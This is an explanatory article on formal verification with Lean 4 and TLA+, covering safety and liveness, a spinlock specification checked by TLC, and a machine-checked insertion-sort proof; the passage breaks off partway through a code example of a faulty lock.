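# Formal verification of software with Lean 4 and TLA+: what each tool can prove and how far the proofs can be trusted

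## Specifications, programs and machine checking

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program, or the design of a system, has a precisely stated property. Someone describes in a formal language what the system does and what it should do, and a computer checks the argument that the first satisfies the second. People use many languages for this, including TLA+ and Lean 4. TLA+ is a language for describing systems with many parts running at once. Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

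### Testing and verification

Programmers usually look for errors in software by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Each test checks one run. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, so even a very large set of tests covers only a tiny fraction of them.

Concurrent programs are even harder to test. They run several threads (separate sequences of instructions) at once in shared memory, and the same input can give different results depending on the order in which the threads' steps run. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in more than five trillion. Testers don't normally control the order, which the operating system and hardware determine, so an order that causes a failure may never occur during testing.

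In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Leslie Lamport concludes that running tests on code is a poor way to uncover basic mistakes in a design, above all when the system is concurrent or distributed, though he does not dismiss testing for finding ordinary coding errors. He adds that programmers who find a design error only when testing code usually patch it in a way that leaves other instances of the problem and may introduce new ones. Lamport designed TLA+ and so has an interest in promoting it, but his conclusion is supported by the fact that events in such systems can occur in far more orders than tests can cover.

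Verification covers every behaviour of a system, so it needs a description from which all those behaviours follow. Every verified claim therefore consists of a description of the system, a property, and an argument that the description satisfies the property. "This lock is verified" means very little until one knows which description of the lock and which property the speaker has in mind. In *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), a property is a set of executions, and a program has the property when every possible execution of the program belongs to that set.

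As Lamport points out, TLA+ can express that every possible behaviour ends in a correct state, but not that 99% of them do. A description of a system also leaves out most of the physical world. If it has no variable for elapsed time or power consumption, no proof about it can establish how long a thread waits or how hot the processor gets.

### A lock that several threads share

A spinlock ensures that only one thread at a time uses a shared resource, such as a list. A flag in memory shows whether the lock is free or taken, and a thread that finds it taken keeps checking ("spinning") until it is free. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well AI systems write formal models, uses the spinlock from the Asterinas operating system as its simplest case. In the paper's TLA+ model, a thread is always in one of four positions: idle, trying, spinning or locked.

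Three rules govern the lock. An idle thread may begin trying. A trying or spinning thread may look at the flag; if the flag is free, the thread sets it to taken and becomes locked, and otherwise the thread spins. A locked thread may release the lock, which sets the flag to free and makes the thread idle again. In the second rule, the thread looks at the flag and sets it in a single indivisible step, for which processors have a special instruction.

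A state is the value of every variable at one moment. Here that means the flag and the position of each thread. A behaviour is a sequence of states that the system can go through. This is the start of one behaviour with two threads, A and B:

| What happens | Flag | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | free | idle | idle |
| A begins trying | free | trying | idle |
| B begins trying | free | trying | trying |
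| A looks at the flag | taken | locked | trying |
| B looks at the flag | taken | locked | spinning |
| A releases the lock | free | idle | spinning |
| B looks at the flag | taken | idle | locked |

The most important property is mutual exclusion, which means that at most one thread is locked at a time. It should be an invariant, a condition true in every reachable state. With two threads there are 32 ways to fill in a row of the table (two values of the flag, four positions for each thread), and following the rules from the start reaches 14 of them. None of these 14 has both threads locked. Some of the other 18 violate mutual exclusion, for example a free flag with both threads locked, but no behaviour reaches them.

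Suppose a programmer splits the second rule, so that a thread reads the flag in one step and sets it in the next. A reads the flag and finds it free, and then B does too. A sets the flag and takes the lock, and then B does the same. Both threads now hold the lock, so mutual exclusion has failed. This happens only if B reads the flag in the short gap between A's two steps, so a test might run the faulty lock a million times without triggering the failure. An argument that covers every behaviour must include this one, provided that the description treats reading and setting the flag as separate steps.

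### Safety and liveness

Mutual exclusion is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. A lock that never lets any thread in satisfies it. Ruling out such a lock requires a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every thread trying to acquire the lock eventually does. Lamport introduced both terms in a 1977 paper. He explains in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that he needed them because the older notions, a correct final result and termination, did not suit algorithms meant to run forever.

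Alpern and Schneider defined the distinction between safety and liveness precisely. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which an execution that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. For example, once two threads have held the same lock at the same time, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, a thread that has waited a year for a lock may still get it. No finite record of a run can therefore refute a liveness property, so ordinary testing cannot check liveness, even in principle.

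They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution except those in S but outside P. The intersection of S and L is exactly P, and L is a liveness property. The split is useful in practice because the two parts need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, one shows that no step leads out of the good states. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing until the good thing happens and that cannot decrease forever.

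The spinlock does not yet have the liveness property above. Its three rules state only what threads may do, so every thread could stop without breaking them. Even if all threads keep running, A might repeatedly take and release the lock while B checks the flag only when it is taken. To exclude this, the description needs a fairness condition, for instance that a thread that infinitely often has the chance to take the lock eventually takes it. Adding the condition does not show that the real hardware and operating system meet it. Lamport reports that engineers often leave fairness out and check only whether the system does something wrong. He thinks this is a reasonable place to start, since such errors are in practice more numerous and harder to find than failures to act.

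### Searching and proving

There are two main ways to supply the argument. One is to use a program called a model checker to search the reachable states, which doesn't require the user to understand why the lock works. The model checker starts from the initial state, applies every rule in every possible way, and tests the invariant in each new state until no new states appear. For two threads and a spinlock, this takes no noticeable time. If the program finds a state that violates the invariant, it prints the behaviour that led there.

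The search has to be finite, so someone must fix the number of threads at two, three or five, say, and the result applies only to that number. Merz (2019) explains in *Formal specification and verification* that a positive verdict holds for the particular model checked, and that the engineer has to judge whether it gives enough confidence about other cases. Most people would be happy to extrapolate from three threads to thirty for the spinlock, but doing so is much less obviously justified for a protocol with message queues and machines that fail.

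The other way is to write a proof and have a computer check it step by step. A proof can treat the number of threads as an unknown, so one argument covers every number. It usually shows that some condition, often stronger than the one we want to prove, is true at the start and that each rule preserves it. Finding that condition requires understanding the system, and the details take time to write out. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes an attempt to prove correct a protocol that keeps the memory caches of a multiprocessor consistent. The attempt took two person-years and produced a 1,900-line specification (a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must do) and about 6,000 lines of proof written for human readers.

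No tool can determine, for every program and every property, whether the program has the property. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a decider existed, it would be wrong about a program that runs the decider on its own text and then does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs share or all lack.

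A search avoids this limit by covering only finitely many states. A proof checker avoids it because checking a given proof is a mechanical task, even where no general method exists for finding one. Tools that look for proofs automatically sometimes run out of time without an answer.

A proof checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the statement follows from the axioms, and a model checker is sound if it reports success only when the model has the property. A sound checker may still fail on some true claims, but that only wastes its users' time, whereas an unsound checker can pass a false claim. De Moura, Kong and colleagues note in *The Lean Theorem Prover* that programs built to find proofs automatically have often given up guaranteed soundness for power and speed, leaving little besides their authors' good intentions to ensure that the results are correct. Interactive provers require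 a justification for every step, down to the axioms. But soundness concerns only the argument, so even a sound checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong description of the lock.

### TLA+

According to Merz, Lamport's interest in proofs goes back to a flawed mutual-exclusion algorithm he submitted in the early 1970s. Around 1990 he devised the Temporal Logic of Actions, a logic for reasoning about sequences of states. Over the following years he built the language TLA+ on it, adding set theory and a way to divide large specifications into modules. He meant TLA+ for describing systems "above the code level". His example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. This description specifies the method exactly but leaves open how many bits an integer has and what the program should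 do with a negative number. A TLA+ specification of the spinlock is similarly abstract. It consists of a formula for the initial state and a formula for the allowed steps, and is not run in production.

TLA+ is a specification language that existed before its model checker, TLC. Many people take TLA+ itself to be a model checker, and *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search*, an essay by a developer of TLA+ tools, describes how newcomers get this idea (a DSL, or domain-specific language, is one made for a single purpose). In the later 1990s, hardware designers at Digital Equipment Corporation wrote TLA+ specifications and proved things about them by hand. Yuan Yu then proposed a model checker for the language. In a note on the paper by Yu and colleagues, Lamport recalls warning him that it would be impossible. TLC was presented in 1999, intended partly to catch mistakes before anyone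 spent months trying to prove something untrue. Its designers said that the systems they cared about were too large for model checking to verify completely.

*A TLA+ Proof System* (Chaudhuri, Doligez and colleagues, 2008) introduced machine-checked proofs for TLA+. It extended the language with a notation for proofs and added a program that splits each proof into small claims and passes them to other provers. A second model checker, Apalache, works with formulas instead of individual states. TLA+ is the language, and TLC is one of several tools for it. The two are easy to confuse because TLC is the tool engineers use most, and few of them write formal proofs.

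### Lean

Leonardo de Moura and Soonho Kong began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. De Moura had previously worked on Z3, a widely used automatic prover. According to *Lean 4* (de Moura and Ullrich, 2021), Lean was originally meant to be a library for automating proofs inside other systems and a bridge between automatic and interactive proving. It later became a proof assistant in its own right. From 2017, users could write tactics (commands that construct part of a proof automatically) in Lean itself. In the same year, a community started Mathlib, the large library of formal mathematics for which Lean is now best known.

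De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich started Lean 4 in 2018 and presented it in January 2021. They rewrote almost all of the system in Lean itself, so the language had to become practical, with a compiler that produces C code. A programmer can write a function in Lean, prove a theorem about it in the same file, and compile the function. A small program called the kernel checks every finished proof, whether a user wrote it or a tactic generated it.

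Lean is well known in mathematics, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists software, hardware and protocols among the things people can verify with it. Amazon Web Services has used Lean in software projects since 2023. According to de Moura (2024), in *Lean 4*, one of them is a verified library of random-sampling routines for protecting privacy in data analysis, which runs twice as fast as the unverified code it replaced.

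Lean and TLA+ differ less in what they can state than one might expect. In the TLA+ mailing list thread *Lean vs TLA+* (Petar, 2020), Stephan Merz guessed that one could construct a model of Lean's logic inside TLA+, and Ron Pressler replied that one could define TLA+'s underlying logic inside Lean. The practical difference is in what each language provides. TLA+ has states, steps and "eventually" built in, and TLC can search a spinlock model within minutes of someone writing it. In Lean, the user must first define what a thread, a step and a behaviour are, or find a library that does. Pressler estimated that modelling real systems in TLA+ is perhaps a tenth as difficult as in Lean. His figure deserves some caution because he was writing before Lean 4 and addressing fellow TLA+ users.

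## How a proof about a program is built in Lean 4

A program that takes an input and returns an output needs much less preparation in Lean than the spinlock does, because functions are already part of the language. Insertion sort is such a program. Its correctness proof relies on an unusual idea of what a proof is, and is short enough to go through in full.

### Propositions as types

In most programming languages, a type classifies data. In Lean, `Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `List Nat` is the type of lists of natural numbers, and `Nat → Nat` is the type of functions that take a natural number and return one. A colon links an expression to its type, as in `5 : Nat`. Checking that an expression has a given type is a mechanical task that compilers routinely do.

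Lean uses the same machinery for logic. A statement is a type, and the elements of that type are the proofs of the statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares a real number ρ, written `ρ : ℝ`, with a proof h that ρ is less than 1, written `h : ρ < 1`. A statement is true if it has an element as a type, and false if it has none. Lean checks a proof by checking that an expression, or term, has the right type.

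An implication `p → q` is a function type. Its elements are functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q. Here is a complete theorem:

```lean
theorem keep (p q : Prop) : p → q → p :=
  fun hp hq => hp
```

`Prop` is the type of statements. The theorem is that if p holds, then q implies p. The proof term, which comes after `:=`, is a function that takes a proof `hp` of p and a proof `hq` of q and returns `hp`. If the last word were `hq`, Lean would report an error, because `hq` is a proof of q, not p.

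Other statements work in a similar way:

| Statement | What a proof of it is |
|---|---|
| `p ∧ q` (p and q) | a pair, with a proof of p and a proof of q |
| `p ∨ q` (p or q) | a proof of p or a proof of q, with a label for which one it is |
| `¬p` (not p) | a function from proofs of p to proofs of `False`, a statement that has no proof |
| `∀ n, P n` (every n has property P) | a function that takes any n and returns a proof of `P n` |

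In the last row, the type of the result depends on the argument's value, so given 7, the function returns a proof about 7. Logicians call such types dependent types. According to Lean's tutorial, the kernel treats proving a theorem and defining a function as the same operation. It also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so later work can depend on a theorem being true but not on how someone proved it.

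### From source text to the kernel

People rarely write long proofs directly as terms. They usually write tactics, and Lean constructs the term from them:

```lean
theorem keep' (p q : Prop) : p → q → p := by
  intro hp hq
  exact hp
```

The word `by` switches to tactics. Lean then displays a goal, which is the statement still to prove together with the available assumptions. The goal starts as `p → q → p`. The tactic `intro hp hq` turns the two conditions into assumptions and leaves `p` as the goal. The tactic `exact hp` supplies the proof of `p`, and Lean reports that no goals remain. The two tactics construct `fun hp hq => hp`, the same term as before, which the command `#print keep'` displays.

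Lean's reference manual divides the processing of a file into stages. A parser first turns the characters into a tree that represents their structure. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much smaller and leaves nothing implicit. It expands abbreviations and fills in types that the author left out. For example, it uses the types of x and y to determine which ordering `x ≤ y` refers to. The elaborator also runs tactics. The result is a term, and the kernel checks that it has the type the theorem states. If it does, Lean stores the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

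Functions go through one more stage, compilation. The compiler removes proof terms before it generates code, as de Moura and Ullrich explain in *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language*, so a proof inside a program takes no time or memory when the program runs.

The kernel can be small because the elaborator has already done the guessing and searching. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated, and according to Lean's manual, a bug in one does not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks the term that the tactic produces. The kernel has caught such bugs in practice. Lean's release notes for September 2026 report that version 4.34 fixed a fault in `grind`, one of the main automatic tactics, which had produced proofs that the kernel rejected for some integer expressions. This protection assumes that the kernel is correct and that the proof relies on no unwarranted axioms.

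### Insertion sort

Insertion sort builds a sorted list by putting one element at a time into its place. *Week 9*, a chapter of online course notes, proves it correct in Lean. With shorter names, the program consists of two functions:

```lean
def ins (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: ins x ys

def isort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => []
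  | y :: ys => ins y (isort ys)
```

The notation `y :: ys` means a list with first element `y` and remaining elements `ys`. The function `ins` inserts `x` into a sorted list. If the list is empty, the result is `[x]`. If `x` is at most the first element, `x` goes in front. Otherwise, the first element stays where it is and `ins` inserts `x` into the rest. The function `isort` sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element into the result. For `[3, 1, 2]`, it sorts `[1, 2]`, which is already in order, and then inserts 3 after both elements to get `[1, 2, 3]`.

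The specification has two parts:

```lean
abbrev Ordered (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def Correct (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Ordered (f xs) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`Ordered l` means that each element of l is less than or equal to every element after it. `Perm` means that two lists contain the same elements the same number of times. A sorting function is correct if, for every list xs, its output is ordered and is a permutation of xs. A function that always returns the empty list meets only the first condition, and a function that returns its input unchanged meets only the second. The prose in *Week 9* mistakenly gives the empty list as an example for the second condition too, an error Lean doesn't detect because it checks the code in a file and ignores the commentary. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter in the Software Foundations textbook for another proof assistant,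 Rocq, uses the same two conditions.

Most of the work is in two lemmas about `ins`. The first is that inserting x into a list gives a permutation of the list with x in front:

```lean
theorem ins_perm (x : Nat) (l : List Nat) :
    (ins x l).Perm (x :: l) := by
  induction l with
  | nil => exact List.Perm.refl _
  | cons y ys ih =>
    simp only [ins]
    split
    · exact List.Perm.refl _
    · exact (ih.cons y).trans (List.Perm.swap x y ys)
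```

The proof is by induction on the list. For the empty list, both sides are `[x]`. For a list `y :: ys`, the induction hypothesis `ih` is that the claim holds for `ys`. The tactic `simp only [ins]` replaces `ins` by its definition, and `split` makes one goal for each branch of the `if`. In the first branch, the two lists are identical. In the second, the result is `y` followed by `ins x ys`. This is a permutation of `y :: x :: ys` by the induction hypothesis, and swapping the first two elements gives `x :: y :: ys`.

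The second lemma is that inserting into an ordered list gives an ordered list:

```lean
theorem ins_ordered (x : Nat) (l : List Nat) (h : Ordered l) :
    Ordered (ins x l)
```

This proof is also by induction. In the base case, the result has one element, so it is ordered. For `y :: ys`, y is at most every element of ys because the original list was ordered. If x ≤ y, the result is `x :: y :: ys`, and x is also at most every element of ys. If x is greater than y, the result is `y :: ins x ys`. The induction hypothesis shows that `ins x ys` is ordered, but we still need y to be at most every element in it. By the first lemma, those elements are just x and the elements of ys, and y is at most all of them. In *Week 9* this argument takes 27 lines of Lean.

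The rest is short:

```lean
theorem isort_ordered : ∀ xs : List Nat, Ordered (isort xs)
  | []      => List.Pairwise.nil
  | y :: ys => ins_ordered y (isort ys) (isort_ordered ys)

theorem isort_perm : ∀ xs : List Nat, (isort xs).Perm xs
  | []      => List.Perm.refl _
  | y :: ys => (ins_perm y (isort ys)).trans ((isort_perm ys).cons y)

theorem isort_correct : Correct isort :=
  fun xs => ⟨isort_ordered xs, isort_perm xs⟩
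```

These proofs are functions that do induction by recursion. To prove that `isort (y :: ys)` is ordered, `isort_ordered` calls itself on `ys` to get a proof that `isort ys` is ordered, and passes this proof to the lemma.

This is why the theorem covers lists of every length. `isort_correct` is a function that returns a proof for any list it receives. For a list of a million elements, `isort_ordered` would call itself a million times and stop at the empty list. Nobody has to run it, because the kernel checks once that the function has the right type, which guarantees a proof exists for every list. A user can also check one list at a time with the tactic `decide`. It evaluates a statement such as "`isort [3, 1, 4]` is ordered" and, much like a test, produces a proof about that list only.

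The theorem does not cover speed. On a list of n distinct elements in descending order, `isort` makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, about half a trillion for a million elements, and the theorem would still hold if it made more. To prove a bound, one would have to define a version of the function that counts its comparisons. Few people need to write the correctness proof themselves, since Mathlib contains an insertion sort for general orderings, with a proof of correctness (LeanSearch, *Mathlib.Data.List.Sort*).

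### Termination and partial functions

The proof `isort_ordered` refers to itself, which looks suspiciously like circular reasoning. It is legitimate because each call concerns a shorter list. Without such a restriction, one could write

```lean
theorem absurdity : 1 = 0 := absurdity
```

and the term after `:=` would have exactly the right type. Functions cause the same problem. A function that never returns could have any result type at all, including `1 = 0`, as Lean's blog post on recursive definitions explains. Lean therefore accepts an ordinary recursive definition only with evidence that the recursion ends.

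The simplest evidence that a function terminates is that it calls itself only on smaller parts of its input, as `ins` and `isort` do with the tail of the list they receive. The core language has no recursive definitions, but it provides a recursor for lists. Given a result for the empty list and a way to get from the result for a tail to the result for the whole list, the recursor yields a result for every list. The elaborator rewrites `isort` in terms of this recursor, and any function it can rewrite this way must terminate. The compiler starts from the original recursive version.

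Some functions end for a less obvious reason. For example, a function that goes through an array by increasing an index ends because the distance to the end of the array shrinks. In such cases the programmer can name a quantity that decreases with every call, and Lean requires a proof that it does. Lean often finds both the quantity and the proof automatically, but whether it succeeds can depend on small details of the code. Lean's manual has a function `countdown'` that returns the numbers below n in descending order, calling itself on n − 1 until n is zero. The function ends on every input whether it tests for zero with `n == 0` or `n = 0`. Lean rejects the version with `n == 0`, which computes a true-or-false value, and accepts the one with `n = 0`, which is a statement.

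A programmer can also skip the termination proof by marking a function `partial`, which suits a server that should never stop. The kernel treats such a function as a constant with a type but no definition, so almost nothing can be proved about what it returns. Lean still requires the result type to have at least one element, because otherwise the function could serve as a proof of a false statement. For some functions, including those that return either a value or nothing, Lean offers an intermediate option in which it proves that the function satisfies its defining equation, even though the function may run forever on some inputs. The keyword `unsafe` lifts the restrictions altogether, and any definition that uses an unsafe one must also be marked `unsafe`.

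When an operation is undefined for some input, as division is for zero, Lean returns a default value. So 1/0 = 0, and for natural numbers 0 − 1 = 0. Lean's developers chose this so that users do not have to prove at every step that a denominator is not zero. As a result, some familiar equations fail. For natural numbers, n − 1 + 1 = n is false when n is 0, which is easy to forget when writing a specification.

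### Loops and changing variables

Insertion sort as written above never changes a variable, but a lot of practical code does. Lean has a notation for such code:

```lean
def total (a : Array Nat) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut acc := 0
  for x in a do
    acc := acc + x
  return acc
```

This function adds up the elements of an array. `let mut` introduces a variable that later lines can change. Lean translates the block into an ordinary function, in which each round of the loop receives the current value of `acc` and passes a new value to the next. The claim `total a = a.sum`, where `a.sum` is the library's definition of a sum, is therefore an ordinary statement about a function.

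One can prove the claim by unfolding this translation, but it quickly becomes unpleasant to read. The tactic `mvcgen` works on the program text instead. It computes weakest preconditions. Given what should be true after an instruction, it finds the least demanding condition that guarantees this if it holds before the instruction. If `acc` should be 10 after `acc := acc + x`, then `acc + x` must be 10 before. Working backwards like this, `mvcgen` reduces the claim about the program to purely logical claims, called verification conditions.

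Loops need human help because the number of rounds is unknown. The user supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and that every round preserves. For `total`, the invariant is that `acc` equals the sum of the elements visited so far. Three conditions remain to be proved. The invariant must hold at the start, when no elements have been visited and `acc` is 0. If it holds before a round, it must still hold after the round adds the next element to `acc`. After the last round, it must imply that `acc` is the sum of the whole array. `grind` proves all three in the almost identical example in Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*.

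The same tutorial verifies a function that checks a list for duplicates. The function keeps a set of the elements seen so far and returns early when it finds a repeat. If it has returned early, the invariant is that the list contains a duplicate. Otherwise, the invariant is that the set contains exactly the elements visited so far, and that they are all different. The tutorial also gives a shorter, direct proof without `mvcgen`, but that proof depends on details of this small function. For a larger function, the user would have to copy pieces of the program into the proof. `mvcgen` can suggest an invariant to start from, though not one good enough to finish the proof.

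This part of Lean is changing fast. An experimental rewrite, `mvcgen'`, is more than 100 times faster than the original on some synthetic benchmarks, according to Lean's release notes. Version 4.34 has a related tactic, `vcgen`, and lets programmers write specifications inside the program: `requires` for what must be true of a function's input, `ensures` for what is guaranteed about its result, and `invariant` for a loop invariant. Lean displays a warning that this notation is still experimental. The developers scheduled a major release of `vcgen` for version 4.35.

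### What automation does and where it stops

`grind` is a general-purpose tactic modelled on SMT solvers, the family of automatic provers that includes Z3. It assumes the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. Lean's manual compares it to a shared whiteboard, where several engines read the known facts and write new ones. One engine tracks which expressions are equal, so it can derive a = c from a = b and b = c. Others apply theorems from the library, split the problem into cases, or solve equations and inequalities. `grind` produces a proof term, which the kernel checks like any other.

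The user usually still has to choose the structure of the proof. On Lean's home page, a proof that factorials are always positive uses induction on n and then calls `grind` for both cases. This division of labour is fairly typical. The user chooses the induction, the loop invariant and the lemmas, and `grind` fills in steps that a textbook author would call obvious.

Its main weakness is problems that need many case splits. Large puzzles about true-or-false variables can need millions, and the manual recommends `bv_decide` for those. This tactic passes the problem to a SAT solver, a program that specialises in such puzzles, and then verifies the solver's certificate inside Lean.

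`grind` also fails on many more ordinary problems. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) reports results on two sets of problems about integers and natural numbers. The external solver cvc5 found proofs for 1,137 problems in the first set and 1,486 in the second, while `grind` found proofs for 541 and 812. If cvc5's answers are right, `grind` missed at least 596 true statements in the first set and 674 in the second.

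Some of these failures result from the order in which `grind` tries steps. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, added a step that looks ahead before choosing a case split, and ran it only after the standard version had failed. With this addition, `grind` proved five theorems on which it otherwise runs out of time. They also trained four models to predict the right split in advance, but none did better than random choice. This suggests to me that failures of this kind will remain hard to predict, even as the tactic improves.

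### What Lean can express, and what a failed proof means

Lean's logic can prove "almost any conventional mathematical theorem", according to its tutorial, and a program defined in Lean is a mathematical object like any other. A user can state that two functions always give the same result, that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program, or that decoding a message undoes encoding it. For the spinlock, a user could define the three rules as a relation between states and express mutual exclusion for any number of threads as a theorem.

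The main limit on what can be proved is which definitions are available. Until the August 2026 release, Lean's floating-point type was opaque, meaning that it had no definition that proofs could use, so little could be proved about code that used it.

An attempt to prove a claim can fail even when the claim is true. For example, someone might try to prove by induction on the list that a summing loop which starts from 0 returns the sum. After the first element x, the loop continues from x, but the induction hypothesis covers only loops that start from 0, so it does not apply. The induction works if the claim is strengthened to say that a loop starting from any value s returns s plus the sum.

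`bv_decide` can report a counterexample to a true claim. The release notes for version 4.34 give an example with a function g on 8-bit numbers and the assumption that d equals a combination of a and b. On its own, `bv_decide` treats g applied to d and g applied to that combination as unrelated unknowns, so it reports a counterexample in which they differ, which is impossible because the inputs are equal. The proof succeeds when `bv_decide` runs inside `grind`, which has already derived that the two are equal.

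Showing that a claim is false means proving its negation, which can be easy. The list `[1, 2]` refutes the claim that `isort` always returns a list in descending order, and `decide` can confirm this by calculation. But Turing's result rules out a method that works for every claim, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, if Lean's logic is consistent, some statements can be expressed in it but neither proved nor refuted.

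## How the TLC model checker examines a TLA+ specification

A TLA+ specification is a formula that is true of some behaviours and false of others. The spinlock formula is true of the behaviours that start with a free flag and idle threads and then follow the three rules. For a fixed set of threads, TLC searches the states that these behaviours can reach.

### The spinlock in TLA+

The specification below closely follows an AI-generated one from Cheng and colleagues, with shorter names:

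```tla
---- MODULE Spinlock ----
EXTENDS Naturals, FiniteSets
CONSTANT Threads
VARIABLES flag, pc
vars == <<flag, pc>>

Init == /\ flag = FALSE
        /\ pc = [t \in Threads |-> "idle"]

StartLock(t) == /\ pc[t] = "idle"
                /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "trying"]
                /\ flag' = flag

Acquire(t) == /\ pc[t] \in {"trying", "spinning"}
              /\ IF flag = FALSE
                 THEN /\ flag' = TRUE
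                      /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "locked"]
                 ELSE /\ flag' = flag
                      /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "spinning"]

Unlock(t) == /\ pc[t] = "locked"
             /\ flag' = FALSE
             /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "idle"]

Next == \E t \in Threads :
          StartLock(t) \/ Acquire(t) \/ Unlock(t)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

MutualExclusion ==
  Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked"}) <= 1
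====
```

Most of this is ordinary logic in ASCII. `==` introduces a definition, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\in` means "is an element of" and `\E` means "there exists". `Threads` is a constant whose value the specification leaves open. The variable `flag` is `TRUE` when the lock is taken. The variable `pc`, short for "program counter", is a function that maps each thread `t` to its position, `pc[t]`.

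`StartLock`, `Acquire` and `Unlock` are actions, which are formulas about two consecutive states. A plain variable name stands for the value before the step, and a name with a prime (`'`) stands for the value after it. `Unlock(t)` is true of a pair of states if t is locked in the first, the flag is free in the second, and `pc` is the same in both except that t has become idle.

`flag' = FALSE` is an equation, not an assignment, which is why `StartLock` needs the line `flag' = flag`. A program variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it, but a TLA+ step may change any variable that the action does not mention. Without that line, `StartLock` would allow the flag to take any value, so a thread could free a lock held by another thread just by starting to try to acquire it. TLC catches this mistake because it stops with an error if an action leaves a variable's new value unspecified.

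`Next` is true of a step if some thread starts trying, looks at the flag or releases the lock. It does not restrict which thread goes next, so it covers every order in which the threads' steps can interleave.

### Steps that change nothing

In the definition of `Spec`, the symbol `[]` means "always", and `[Next]_vars` is short for `Next \/ (vars' = vars)`. So every step must either satisfy `Next` or be a stuttering step, which leaves both variables unchanged.

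Stuttering steps make it possible to combine specifications. A real lock is part of a larger system in which many other things happen between two changes of the flag. If every step had to change `flag` or `pc`, the larger system would violate the lock's specification even if the lock worked perfectly. Stuttering steps leave both variables unchanged, so they allow any amount of other activity between those changes.

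They also allow the lock to stop forever. The blog post *Weak and Strong Fairness* illustrates this with a clock that ticks from noon to 1 pm and then to 2 pm, after which its owner throws it into a lake. The specification allows this. Stopping cannot violate an invariant, because the repeated state already satisfied it, but it can violate a liveness property.

### The search

TLC also needs a configuration file:

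```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANT Threads = {A, B}
INVARIANT MutualExclusion
```

`A` and `B` are just names here, and TLC treats them as two different values with no other properties.

TLC maintains a set of the states it has found and a queue of the states whose successors it has yet to compute. The procedure in the 1999 paper by Yu and colleagues is essentially this:

1. Compute the initial states, test the invariant in each, and put them in the set and the queue.
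2. Take the state at the front of the queue and compute every state that can follow it. If there are none, report a deadlock.
3. Discard each successor that is already in the set.
4. Test the invariant in each new successor. If it fails, stop and print the behaviour that leads there. Otherwise, add the successor to the set, with a pointer to the state it came from, and to the end of the queue.
5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

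This is breadth-first search, and TLC's current documentation, *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*, still describes the same two data structures. TLC computes successors by evaluating an action from left to right. `Unlock(t)` gives a successor only if `pc[t] = "locked"` is true, in which case the equations for `flag'` and `pc'` give the new values. An action can also contain a condition such as `x' \in {1, 2, 3}`, which gives three successors.

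TLC cannot handle everything that TLA+ can express, because it works by listing elements. *Specifying Systems* (Lamport, 2002) gives the example of `{i \in 0..5 : i < 4}` and `{i \in Nat : i < 4}`. Both are the set of numbers from 0 to 3, but TLC can evaluate only the first, because it would have to start evaluating the second by listing all the natural numbers.

For the spinlock with two threads, the search finds these states, each written as the flag, the position of A and the position of B:

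| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (free, idle, idle) |
| 1 | (free, trying, idle), (free, idle, trying) |
| 2 | (free, trying, trying), (taken, locked, idle), (taken, idle, locked) |
| 3 | (taken, locked, trying), (taken, trying, locked) |
| 4 | (taken, locked, spinning), (taken, spinning, locked) |
| 5 | (free, idle, spinning), (free, spinning, idle) |
| 6 | (free, trying, spinning), (free, spinning, trying) |

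In every state, each thread has exactly one action available, so the 14 states have 28 successors in total. Of these, 13 are new and TLC discards the other 15. The states in the last row lead only to states already in the table, so the queue empties and the search ends. There are infinitely many behaviours, since A can take and release the lock any number of times before B gets it, but they visit only these 14 states.

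Large specifications need a lot of memory, so TLC stores only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state in the set. There is a very small chance that two states share a fingerprint and TLC skips one of them. TLC cannot turn a fingerprint back into a state, so to print a failing behaviour it follows the pointers back to the start and recomputes the states along the way. When the set no longer fits in memory, TLC continues on disk, but much more slowly. *TLC Model Checker*, a set of online notes based on Markus Kuppe's master's thesis, mentions a run that lasted several weeks.

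### A failing behaviour

To describe the faulty lock with the split test-and-set, we need a new position, "entering", for a thread that has found the flag free but not yet set it. Two actions replace `Acquire`:

```tla
Look(t) == /\ pc[t] \in {"trying", "spinning"}
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] =
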